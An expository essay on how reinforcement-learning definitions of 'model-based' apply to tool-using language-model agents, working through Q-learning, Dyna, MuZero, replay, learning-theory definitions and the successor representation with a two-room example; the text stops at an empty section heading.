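# What "model-based" means in reinforcement learning, and whether language-model agents qualify

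## Reinforcement learning and the language-model agent to be classified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Textbooks divide its methods into two families. Model-based methods use a model of the environment, meaning some way of predicting what an action will lead to. Model-free methods don't use one and instead learn from experience which actions lead to reward. This division is easy to apply to a small program whose parts anyone can inspect, but much harder to apply to the AI agents in wide use in 2026. Most of these agents are large language models, which are neural networks trained first on enormous amounts of text and then with reinforcement learning. They carry out tasks with software tools. Specialists disagree about which family such an agent belongs to, largely because they mean different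 things by "model-based". The question matters because several arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that the AI has a model of the world and plans with it.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, s, and the agent takes an action, a. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the environment then moves to state s′, and the reward function, r(s, a), gives the number the agent receives. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* illustrates this with a grid of six squares, where one square gives a reward of 10 and another gives a reward of −10. The policy is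 a small neural network that takes the agent's position as input and outputs probabilities for up, down, left and right.

The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole run, so the quantity that matters is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onward if the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. Both are forecasts of reward only, so an action value of 10 does not indicate which states the agent will pass through to earn that return.

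In reinforcement learning, "model" has a narrow meaning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the transition function and the reward function together. In machine learning generally, people call any trained network a model, and a language model is a model of text that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a document. We therefore can't tell from the phrase "language model" whether an agent is model-based. The classification depends mostly on the transition model, which is anything that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state.

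Chen and colleagues describe a model-based algorithm as typically working in two stages. It estimates a model of the environment from data, then computes a policy as if the estimate were accurate, using dynamic programming (roughly, calculating the values of earlier states from those of later ones). A model-free algorithm learns a value function or a policy directly from the data. The model takes memory and computation, but the agent can reuse it for a new task without gathering new data. Chen and colleagues also report that model-based algorithms reach the best possible sample efficiency in all three of the data-gathering settings they study, whereas many classical model-free methods fall short in some cases. Those results apply to problems with finitely many states and actions and a separate entry for each. It is still unknown whether a model-free method could match them in every case while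 using less memory.

Stated this way, the contrast classifies learning algorithms. It does not settle how to classify a network trained with a model-free algorithm that learned to predict consequences by other means.

### A choice between two rooms

Suppose an agent starts each run at a hub. Going left takes it through corridor 1 to room A, where it collects a reward of 10. Going right takes it through corridor 2 to room B, where the reward is 4. Nothing is random, and the runs are short enough to use a discount factor of 1.

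Let one agent learn by Q-learning, a standard model-free method. It keeps a table of action values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. After enough runs, the table's entries for the hub are 10 for Left and 4 for Right, so the agent goes Left, although the table does not record where Left leads.

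Another agent keeps a one-step model, a list of what leads to what. Going Left at the hub leads to corridor 1, corridor 1 leads to room A, and room A gives a reward of 10. The list has similar entries for the other side. To choose, this agent chains the entries together, finds a reward of 10 on the left and 4 on the other side, and also goes Left. So far, an observer who saw only their choices could not tell the two agents apart.

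Now room A's reward falls to 0. Each agent is placed directly in room A, collects nothing, and is returned to the hub. The agent with the model updates only room A's reward in its list, recalculates the values of Left and Right as 0 and 4, and goes Right on its first attempt. The Q-learning agent also updates only its entry for room A. Its hub entries are still 10 for Left and 4 for Right, so it goes Left.

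It will go on doing so for a while, because the update carries news back only one step at a time. Even with α = 1, where each new observation overwrites the old value completely, the agent wastes two trips. On the first it corrects the entry for corridor 1, and on the second the entry for Left at the hub. With α = 0.5 it wastes five. The model's advantage depends on the visit to the empty room, however. Had nobody shown the agents that room A no longer paid, both would have gone Left on the next run. (Changing where the corridors lead, instead of what a room pays, separates further kinds of agent, including those that store predictions of which states they will visit.)

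### Making and running the example agent

The agent to be classified is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. It first learns to predict text, then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. Afterward, its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) stay fixed while it works.

The first stage is pretraining. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. As Wolfe explains, nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers. There is no reward at this stage, and the network takes no actions. But the text it learns to predict contains many descriptions of actions and their results, such as recipes, bug reports,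 chess games, and logs of computer commands with their output.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The essay estimates that the later shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a network can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If that is roughly right, and the reinforcement learning stage does not run for vastly longer than pretraining, most of what the example agent has stored about the world probably comes from pretraining, which is not reinforcement learning.

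In the reinforcement-learning stage the network is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. A table is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 1,000 tokens long is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. Training therefore changes the network's weights directly, by a policy-gradient method. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent attempts a task and receives a return G, and for each action it took, training makes this update:

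θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the weights and α again for the learning rate. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s; θ), is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s. The baseline b is a reference level, such as the average return of recent attempts. An attempt's actions become more likely if its return exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short.

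The formula contains no transition function because the environment's probabilities do not depend on θ. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions, π(a | s; θ), and the environment's probabilities for the states that followed, P(s′ | s, a). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out when the sum is differentiated with respect to θ. The method can therefore improve a policy in an environment that nobody has modelled, as long as the agent can try actions there and get a score.

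Later methods keep this core. OpenAI released Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in 2017 and made it the company's default reinforcement-learning algorithm. Policy-gradient training is sensitive to step size, so PPO limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. It usually gets its baseline from an additional network that estimates values. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops that network. Instead, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

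The two rooms show what the baseline does. Suppose a policy goes Left nine times in ten and room A gives a reward of 0. REINFORCE with b = 0 multiplies the update for a trip Left by zero, so the agent learns only from its rare trips Right. Under GRPO, a group of four attempts might contain three trips Left, each with reward 0, and one trip Right, with reward 4. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so each trip Left scores about −0.6 and the trip Right about +1.7. The update then moves probability from Left to Right. With either method, the agent has to make the trips to learn from them. Seeing the empty room beforehand would not help, because this policy has no input for what the agent saw earlier. A language model does have such an input, the text in its context.

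The example agent trains on tasks that involve tools, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. The network writes out its reasoning and then a tool call, which is a line in a set format that the surrounding software recognises and executes, such as a command to run the tests. The software adds the result to the text, and the network continues reasoning and calling tools until it writes that the job is finished. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues mention this type of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a highly effective way to improve reasoning. In the simplest version, the reward scales the update for every token the agent wrote, including its reasoning. Developers usually leave the tool's replies out of the update because the agent did not choose them. This stage therefore usually has no term that trains the network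 to predict what a tool will return, although pretraining did train it to predict such text wherever it occurred in the data.

Tools also change what a transition is. While the agent is only writing, the next state is the old text plus one token, so the agent has no transition rule to learn. Once it calls a tool, the next state depends on a file system, a website or another person. The interesting question about a world model, meaning a transition model of the agent's environment, is whether the agent can predict the result of the call.

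The agent's weights stay fixed once it has been trained and deployed. It stores what it finds during a task in its context window or in files that its tools can access.

### Two remarks about the same systems

In March 2024 the AI researcher Alex Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* on the forum LessWrong. Turner argued, among other things, that reward in modern reinforcement learning is a tool for controlling the strength of updates to a network. Commenters then disputed whether trained systems pursue their reward, and two of them classified language models in opposite ways.

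One commenter, recounting the history of PPO, wrote that it had been OpenAI's main algorithm for training small networks in the company's model-free period, before OpenAI "moved to model-based RL using Transformer LLMs". The other, AI alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, recalled that in the mid-2010s many people expected future AI to come from model-based reinforcement learning. In Chan's view that expectation proved wrong, because nearly everyone "uses policy gradient variants for RL on SOTA LLMs" (state-of-the-art large language models).

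Chan and the commenter who called the same systems model-based probably don't disagree about the engineering, since OpenAI openly used PPO to fine-tune language models. Chan is looking at the training algorithm. The commenter offered no definition, but the remark makes sense if the label depends on the pretrained network and what it can predict.

In the same comment, Chan warns against confusing the objective that trains a policy with the way the finished policy works, and does not claim that a policy-gradient method must produce a system that cannot plan. Chan says that a shallow grasp of policy gradients, as a way of giving successful runs more weight, can lead people to assume that such training never produces intelligent optimizing behaviour. Chan's examples of mid-2010s systems include both model-free and model-based methods, as textbooks define them. Among them are DQN, a neural-network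 version of Q-learning, and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Chan describes both as containing a component that searches for actions that maximize a learned objective. DQN does this by comparing action values without a transition model, while AlphaZero looks ahead using the rules of the game.

### Four things a definition may look at

A definition of "model-based" may examine the training algorithm, what the agent has stored, the computation that produces a decision, or the agent's behaviour. Identifying which of these a definition examines clears up much of the confusion. Even in the two-room world, an agent can be model-based by one of these criteria but not by another.

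Applied to the training algorithm, "model-based" means that the learning procedure estimated or consulted a transition model, which anyone with the example agent's training code can check. The agent's policy-gradient stage did neither. Pretraining is harder to classify because it consists entirely of prediction but is not reinforcement learning, so the textbook distinction between model-based and model-free methods doesn't cover it.

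It is easy to tell what an agent has stored in a table or a list. In a large network, knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and researchers need experiments to find out whether any of it amounts to a transition model. An agent can also store a model without using it, for example by holding a perfect list of corridors and rooms but never consulting it at the hub.

Agents that store the same things can differ in what they compute at decision time. One agent might use its one-step transition model overnight to update its action values, then choose at the hub in the morning just by looking those values up. In the example agent, part of the decision-time computation may be visible, since the written reasoning can list options and compare their likely results. The rest happens in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, which nobody can simply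 read.

One can test an agent's behaviour without examining its internals by removing the reward from room A, showing the agent the empty room, and watching which way it turns at the hub. But an agent with no model of the corridors would also pass this test if it had the single built-in rule "if room A was empty, go Right".

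## Model-based as having an explicit transition model

Under the explicit-model definition, an agent is model-based if it has an identifiable transition model that its learning or acting procedure consults. The model is identifiable if someone with access to the system can point to the part that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The procedure consults the model if some step feeds a state and an action into that part and uses the result. This definition excludes an agent whose only rule is "if room A was empty, go Right", which chooses well after the reward disappears but stores nothing about where the corridors lead. It also excludes an agent that stores a perfect map of the corridors but never reads it.

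For small programs, this definition usually gives a quick answer. But people who use it disagree about when the agent has to consult the model and what else the agent has to learn.

### Broad and narrow versions

The broadest version comes from the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto. Its chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. The prediction can take two forms. For the sum of a dozen dice, a distribution model gives every possible sum with its probability, while a sample model simulates one roll and reports the sum. A sample model is often much easier to build, and it is enough for simulating experience. The chapter then defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy.

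Under this wording, an agent counts as model-based whether it learned the model or a programmer wrote it, and whether it plans long before a decision or during it.

The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2020) adds the condition that an agent must not only use a model, known or learned, but also learn a value function or policy that covers the whole state space. It describes having a model as having reversible access to the environment, meaning that the agent can return to the same state and try a different action, as people do when they plan in their heads. Ordinary experience is irreversible because the agent has to continue from whatever state its last action led to.

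In the two-room world, the extra condition rules out the agent that keeps a list of what leads to what and works out the values of Left and Right when it reaches the hub, because that agent never learns a general policy or value function. Moerland and colleagues would call its method "planning over a learned model", which they exclude from model-based reinforcement learning, though they note that some researchers would include it. They exclude it because they are defining a part of reinforcement learning, and for them learning a global solution separates reinforcement learning from pure planning. The exclusion seems irrelevant to whether an agent has a model and uses it.

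A narrower version requires the agent to query its model while choosing an action. This requirement relies on the distinction between decision-time planning and background planning, which *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes in detail. In decision-time planning, the agent unrolls the model forward from its current state, compares the predicted outcomes, and picks one action, then repeats the process at the next state. In background planning, the agent uses the model to generate simulated experience and improves its value estimates with it. When it has to act, it looks up those estimates.

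The difference matters when the model is wrong. In the kind of decision-time planning Alver and Precup study, a bad prediction can spoil one choice, but the agent learns its value estimates only from real experience. In background planning, the agent also uses the model's predictions to update those estimates, including the bad predictions. Alver and Precup argue that the two approaches perform equally well in their simplest, table-based forms. With neural networks, they predicted that decision-time planning would do as well or better, partly because simulated experience from an early, inaccurate model can do lasting damage to the value estimates. Their illustrative experiments supported this.

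The narrow version is a good choice for explaining how a finished system picks its actions, because the system can't use a model that its developers deleted after training.

### Dyna

Dyna is the standard example of using a model in the background. Sutton introduced it in 1990 and described Dyna systems as learning a world model as they go, while using approximate dynamic programming to learn and plan. In the simplest form, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step and applies the usual Q-learning update. It also records in a table the reward and next state that followed from that state and action. Then, n times, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, looks up the recorded result, and applies the same Q-learning update as if the step had just happened again. With n = 0, the agent never uses the table, so Dyna-Q is the same as plain Q-learning.

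Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 states. Without planning, the agent took about 25 runs to get close to its best performance. It took about five runs with 5 simulated updates per real step, and three runs with 50.

Dyna-Q also handles the empty room better than Q-learning if it has time for enough simulated updates. After the agent sees that room A has no reward, its entry for Left at the hub is still 10. To correct it, the agent has to re-run corridor 1 in simulation and then re-run Left at the hub. It picks one of the five places at random, then one of the actions it has taken there, so each update has a 1 in 5 chance of re-running corridor 1 and a 1 in 10 chance of re-running Left at the hub. With a learning rate of 1, the correction takes 5 + 10 = 15 simulated updates on average. If the agent gets 50 updates before its next trip, it will go Right about 99 times in 100.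 If it gets none, it will go Left, as the Q-learning agent does.

At the hub, Dyna-Q only compares two action values. It is model-based under the broad definition, which covers consulting a model while learning, but not under the narrow one. If the developers stop training and delete the table of transitions, only a table of action values remains, and nobody could tell from it whether the values came from real experience or simulation. "Model-based" then describes how the agent was trained. This matters for any system that runs with fixed weights, including the example agent.

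The model need not be accurate, either. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shorter path to the goal opened up after 3,000 steps. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent was still model-based, but it never found the new path. Its model did not include that path, so more planning made the agent less likely to explore and find it.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches ahead from the current position using the rules of the game. These rules are an exact transition model because they determine the position that follows each move. The programmers supplied the rules, so AlphaZero did not have to learn them.

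Whether AlphaZero counts as model-based depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which an algorithm estimates a model from data and then plans with it. AlphaZero fits this description poorly because it skips the estimation. Moerland and colleagues, however, list its close relative AlphaGo Zero as model-based reinforcement learning with a known model. AlphaZero likewise qualifies under the explicit-model definition, which requires only that the procedure consult a transition model, as AlphaZero does at every move.

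AlphaZero also trains its network to match the results of its own searches, so the network can play without searching by picking the move it rates highest. In that mode it resembles the frozen Dyna agent, because it learned its policy using a model but now chooses moves without one.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches in much the same way but without access to the rules. One part of its network turns the current observation into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The search uses these predictions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes MuZero as combining learned dynamics in a hidden space with tree search. MuZero is a hard case because it is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, and no term in its training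 objective compares a predicted state with the board or screen that came next.

A model of this kind may be useful for planning without being a faithful picture of the environment. Researchers use the term "value-equivalent" here, and the definition that Alver and Precup give makes it precise. Take any policy, π, that is optimal inside the model m. The model is value-equivalent if that policy does as well as possible in the real environment:

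V(π in the real environment) = V(best policy in the real environment)

This has to hold for every policy that is optimal in m. It says nothing about whether m gets the next state right.

The two-room example shows how weak the condition is. A model could have the corridors swapped, so that Left leads through corridor 2 to room B, which gives a reward of 10, and Right leads through corridor 1 to room A, which gives a reward of 4. All its predictions about where the agent will end up after leaving the hub are wrong. Yet it predicts the right reward for each choice from the hub, and its best policy, going Left, is also the best policy in reality, so the model is value-equivalent. The error would show only after a change. If an agent with this model learned that the real room A was empty, it would set room A's reward to 0, conclude that going Right no longer gave any reward, and go Left, which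 really leads to room A, and get nothing.

MuZero still qualifies as model-based. It has an identifiable component that takes a state and an action, and its search uses that component before each move. The component predicts reward, which is also part of the environment's response, so it is a model in Sutton and Barto's sense. This doesn't mean that MuZero's hidden states correspond to places or objects the way entries in a list of rooms do. Moerland and colleagues cover value-equivalent models separately in their survey, under implicit model-based reinforcement learning.

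### Stored experience as a model

DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, is commonly used as an example of a model-free method, but it stores past transitions in a replay buffer. Each entry records a state, the agent's action, the reward, and the next state. During training, DQN samples entries at random and applies the Q-learning update to them, often reusing the same entry many times.

DQN's experience replay is much like Dyna-Q, which also re-runs old transitions from a table. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) examines this similarity using a general model-based algorithm. In it, the agent takes M real steps, updating its model, and then performs P planning updates with transitions drawn from the model. If P = 0, the algorithm is model-free. DQN fits the template with P above 0 if we count a replay buffer as a model.

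The argument for stretching "model" to include a replay buffer is that a perfect model, queried only about situations the agent has already been in, returns what the buffer already contains, so the updates would be identical. The overlap goes further when predictions are linear. Least-squares temporal-difference learning computes values directly from the data without building a model, and it gives exactly the same answer as fitting a linear model to the same data and solving it fully.

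The experiments support this. On a small grid world, van Hasselt and colleagues compared Q-learning with replay against a Dyna-Q agent whose model was a set of neural networks. Both improved at a similar rate as they made more updates per real step. On Atari games, a replay-based agent beat the published scores of an agent with a learned model, while using less experience and computation.

Unlike a model, a buffer returns nothing for a state the agent has never visited. For a state it does contain, it returns only the action taken and what followed, so the agent can't use it to explore alternatives from its current state. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed the value of exploring alternatives with a model in another grid world, made of four connected rooms. Their agent used a learned model to search several steps ahead before each move, and deeper searches got it to the goal in fewer steps.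 They also note that a model used for choosing actions doesn't need to be as accurate. If it predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks there, finds a wall, and gains the experience needed to correct the model.

Moerland and colleagues call the line between replay and a learned table of transitions very blurry. It is blurry for background use but fairly sharp for decision-time use, because a standard replay buffer can't support planning forward from a new state.

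Blurring the distinction between stored data and a model would also make the term "model-based" less useful. Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch of attempts before discarding it, and those passes count as planning under this definition. If a batch of stored attempts is also a model, then PPO is model-based. Hardly anyone would accept that, and a label that covered both PPO and AlphaZero would distinguish very little. It seems better to require that a model can predict the results of actions the agent did not take.

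### Two definitions from learning theory

Proving theorems about algorithms requires a sharper boundary. In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) acknowledge that a hard and fast rule is difficult to state. Their intuition is that model-based algorithms keep some information about transitions, while model-free ones keep only values. Their formal definition, which they call "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive", is based on memory instead. A full table of transition probabilities for S states and A actions needs one entry for every combination of state, action and next state, or S²A entries. An algorithm is model-free if its memory always grows more slowly than that, written o(S²A).

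Strehl and colleagues introduced Delayed Q-learning, which counts as model-free under this definition because its memory grows only in proportion to SA, the number of states times the number of actions. They proved that it learns to act nearly optimally from a limited amount of experience. It was the first model-free algorithm with such a guarantee, and it showed that an agent can learn efficiently without learning a model. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues still used the same definition, but added that the memory must stay small however many samples the algorithm collects.

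The memory limit, however, is a poor test of whether an agent has a model. Dyna-Q's table stores only one next state and one reward for each state and action, because the method assumes that the environment is deterministic. The table therefore takes about as much memory as the action values themselves, on the order of SA. The test thus classifies Dyna-Q, the standard example of a model-based agent, as model-free, and it does the same with the list of corridors and rooms. A replay buffer that grows forever eventually exceeds the limit and counts as model-based, although it only replays past experience.

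For large neural networks, the test no longer separates model-based from model-free. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens and the state is only the last three tokens. There are then (10⁵)³ = 10¹⁵ states, and the full transition table has (10¹⁵)² × 10⁵ = 10³⁵ entries. A network with a trillion (10¹²) parameters is smaller by a factor of 10²³. Real contexts run to many thousands of tokens, and each extra token multiplies the size of the table by 10¹⁰ while the network stays the same size. Any network anyone could build is therefore model-free by this test, including one whose only purpose is to predict the next state of the world.

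The versions of the explicit-model definition give quite different verdicts on the cases so far, but the memory test gives the same answer for every version.

| Agent | Consults a model at some stage | Fits Moerland and colleagues' definition | Consults a model at decision time | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of corridors and rooms | Yes | No | Yes | Model-free |
| Dyna-Q | Yes | Yes | No | Model-free |
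| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model-free |
| MuZero | Yes, over hidden states | Yes, as an implicit form | Yes | Model-free |
| DQN with a buffer of fixed size | Only if stored experience counts | Borderline | No | Model-free |

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, object to the memory test on similar grounds, saying that it suits tables and gives little insight into algorithms that use function approximation, such as neural networks. Their own definition concerns what the algorithm is allowed to see. Start with a class of functions, G, each of which assigns a number to an observation and an action. These might be candidate value functions or candidate policies. For an observation x, collect the numbers that all the functions in G assign to it:

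Φ(x) = [g(x, a)] for every g in G and every action a

An algorithm is model-free if it accesses an observation x only through Φ(x), the scores that its candidate functions give to x.

A combination lock, simplified from the construction in Sun and colleagues' proof, shows how much this restriction can slow learning. The lock has 20 switches, each set left or right, which gives 2²⁰ settings, a little over a million. After each attempt, a display marks every switch that was wrong, so a learner that models the display can work out the whole combination from one failed attempt. Suppose G contains only the best value function for each possible combination. Once an attempt is over, all these functions give the same score, 1 if the display is clear and 0 if it has any marks. A model-free learner therefore sees only that the attempt failed, and has to keep guessing. More generally, Sun and colleagues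 prove that for a family of problems with H steps, a model-based algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows polynomially with H, while every model-free algorithm that uses this G needs a number that grows like 2^H, or it will do badly on some problem in the family with probability at least one third.

Sun and colleagues point out that the result depends on the choice of G. If G also includes functions that score each switch separately, the scores reveal the display, and an algorithm that still counts as model-free needs only a constant number of attempts. With a table, the restriction disappears, because the class can include a function that gives 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else, and similar functions for the other places. An algorithm that reads these scores always knows where it is. It could build the full list of corridors and rooms and still be "model-free" under the definition.

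Policy-gradient methods are model-free under this definition. REINFORCE needs the gradient of log π(a | s; θ), and Sun and colleagues show that an algorithm can estimate it from the scores alone, by changing each parameter slightly and measuring how the scores change. This matches the usual classification of the example agent's reinforcement-learning stage, but it is weak evidence about the finished agent. A large transformer can represent so many functions that the whole text could probably be recovered from their scores, in which case the restriction excludes almost nothing, as with tables. The definition was designed to prove a separation between kinds of learning algorithm and has no bearing on what a trained network computes.

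### The example agent, by tokens and by tool calls

The explicit-model definition gives different answers for the example agent depending on what one takes to be an action.

Suppose first that each token is an action. The transition model is the rule that adds the token to the text, which is exact, deterministic, and fits in one line of code. Like AlphaZero, the agent has perfect rules supplied from outside. But AlphaZero uses its rules to compare moves before making one, while the example agent computes probabilities for the next token and picks one without using the rule to look ahead. The software that adds the token to the text carries out the transition rather than predicting it.

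Developers could add a search. Beam search, an old technique in machine translation, extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. A system that searched this way for texts with high expected reward would be model-based at the token level. But its model would contain little beyond the rule for adding a token to the text. Unlike the rules of chess, which determine who has won, that rule doesn't determine whether a repaired program will pass its tests, which is what the reward depends on.

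If an action is instead a complete tool call, such as a command to run the tests, no exact rule predicts the tool's reply, and the policy-gradient stage doesn't learn one.

Under GRPO, the agent gets more real experience by attempting the same task several times from the same starting point. These restarts look like the reversible access that Moerland and colleagues describe, so one could argue that the training environment itself serves as a model. But Chen and colleagues study a setting in which the learner may sample the outcome of any action in any state from a simulator, and they devote a chapter to model-free methods for it, including Q-learning. In their terms, an algorithm that samples from a simulator and updates its values or policy directly is still model-free. It is model-based only if it estimates transition probabilities from the samples and plans with the estimate.

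A better objection concerns the network's own ability to predict. Write g for the task, h for the history so far, a for a tool call and o for the reply. Zhu points out that the joint probability of the call and the reply splits into two factors:

p(o, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o | h, a, g)

The first factor is a policy and the second is a transition model. A network that learns to predict whole records of tasks, calls and replies, one token at a time, gets training in both without needing a separate component. Pretraining on ordinary text supplies some of this training. So the example agent's weights may well contain a transition model of its tools. We can query it by having the network write the tool call and then keep writing where the tool's reply would go.

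In normal operation, the surrounding software stops the network at the end of a tool call, runs the tool and pastes in the real reply. The network therefore isn't used to predict the reply, which is when it would act as a transition model. Zhu also warns that a network can predict plausible sequences without having accurately learned what actions lead to, especially for unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

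Written reasoning is harder to classify. Before editing a file, the agent may write that the change will probably break another module, and then choose a different edit because of that prediction. But nobody can point to a part of the system that received a state and an action and returned the next state, and no step of the procedure guarantees that the agent will make such a prediction or act on it. On a strict reading of "identifiable", the agent doesn't qualify. A looser reading could count the agent as consulting a model when it writes down a forecast, but then the classification would vary from one task to the next.

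The example agent as it stands is therefore not model-based. It has an exact model of its own typing but doesn't search it, and it may have an implicit model of its tools, but its procedure doesn't query that model. This supports Chan's classification of such systems over that of the commenter who called them model-based, but only under this definition.

The verdict doesn't follow from the policy-gradient method alone. As Zhu notes, developers can apply policy-gradient updates to simulated runs just as well as to real ones. If they replaced the real websites in the agent's training with a second language model that predicted the result of each click, the update formula would stay the same. But the learning procedure would now use a transition model thousands of times per task, and the agent would be model-based in the way Dyna-Q is. After deployment, with the simulator gone, the agent would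 again choose its actions without a transition model.

### Search with a language model as the simulator

Other systems built from the same kind of network are model-based. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Hao and colleagues used a language model inside a tree search, both to propose actions and to predict the state that each action would produce.

In a block-stacking puzzle, the state is a written description of which block is on which. The language model generates a few possible moves, such as picking up the blue block, and writes a description of the arrangement each would produce. The search program treats these descriptions as new states and prompts the model for further moves from there. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the branches that have looked best so far and uses the scores of later states to update the scores of the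 moves that led to them. When the search ends, the program selects the most promising sequence of moves.

This system meets every part of the explicit-model definition. Its transition model is the language model prompted to describe the next state. The search program queries this model many times before choosing a move, so the system also meets the narrow version of the definition, which requires using the model at decision time. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the transition model is a sample model, because each query produces one possible outcome and repeating the query may produce another.

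More recent systems apply the idea to the web, where simulation lets an agent predict what clicking "place order" would do without actually placing an order. Zhu lists several systems, including WebDreamer, WebEvolver and WebWorld, that use a world model as a separate simulator to predict the consequences of actions and support planning. Other work trains the simulator further. Reinforcement World Model Learning, for example, uses reinforcement learning to make the predicted transitions more accurate. Reinforcement learning can therefore be used to train the transition model as well as the policy.

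Zhu contrasts these with systems that build the knowledge into the policy. Their developers train one network both to act and to predict the results of its actions, then let it act without a separate simulator. These systems fit the explicit-model definition less well. The network was trained to predict the next state, so there is an identifiable function from state and action to outcome, and developers can measure its accuracy. But the system fails the second half of the definition if no step of learning or acting uses those predictions to choose or improve an action. The prediction task may have improved the policy only by giving the network better internal representations. Zhu reports a comparable result from robotics, where a system called Fast-WAM learned to predict future video frames together with its actions. It generated no future frames at run time, yet performed competitively with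 systems that generate them as they act.

The block-stacking system and the example agent could share every weight. They differ by a few hundred lines of ordinary software that gets predictions from the network and compares them. The explicit-model definition therefore classifies whole systems, and the same network can be part of a model-based system or one that isn't. A company can change its agent's classification in an afternoon, without any training, by adding or removing the search program.

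## Model-based as having learned predictive representations

Under the predictive-representation definition, an agent is model-based if what it has learned encodes predictions about future states, whether or not it searches over them. Only the agent's stored knowledge counts, so the search program that determined the block-stacking system's classification no longer matters. Language models look like strong candidates because they spend most of their training on prediction.

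The definition has to require predictions about states, such as which rooms the agent will enter, because even a table of action values predicts reward. For example, an entry of 10 for Left at the hub predicts a reward of 10. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) counts action values as one kind of predictive representation. If predicting reward were enough, the Q-learning agent would be model-based and the label would exclude very little.

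### The successor representation

The best-studied example is the successor representation. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced it on the idea that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. For every state s and every state x, the agent stores M(s, x), the expected discounted number of future visits to x if it starts in s and follows its current policy:

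M(s, x) = E[ 1(s₁ = x) + γ 1(s₂ = x) + γ² 1(s₃ = x) + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E means the expected value, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With γ = 0.9, a place that the agent is sure to visit once, three steps from now, contributes 0.81. (Some authors count the present state too, which makes no difference to the examples below.)

Values follow directly. Let R(x) be the reward that the agent collects in x. The return adds up rewards in the order they arrive, but one can also add them up place by place, multiplying the reward in each place by the discounted number of visits to it. Taking the expected value gives

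V(s) = Σ M(s, x) R(x), summed over all states x.

Value is therefore M times reward. The agent can also keep separate predictions for each action, M(s, a, x), and multiply them by the rewards to get action values. In the two-room world, where the discount factor is 1, the entries for the hub are simple counts.

| Action at the hub | Corridor 1 | Room A | Corridor 2 | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
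| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is 0 in the corridors, 10 in room A and 4 in room B. The value of Left is therefore 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, and the value of Right is 1 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

The agent can learn M without a transition model. After a step from s to s′, it makes this update for every state x:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α (1(s′ = x) + γ M(s′, x) − M(s, x))

This has much the same form as the Q-learning update, with a visit to x in place of the reward. The resemblance goes further. If the only reward in the world were 1 for being in room A, V(s) would equal M(s, A). An agent that learned separate values for enough different rewards would end up with the whole successor representation, one column at a time. (A theorem that infers a world model from competence at many goals relies on a related idea.)

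### Swapping the corridors

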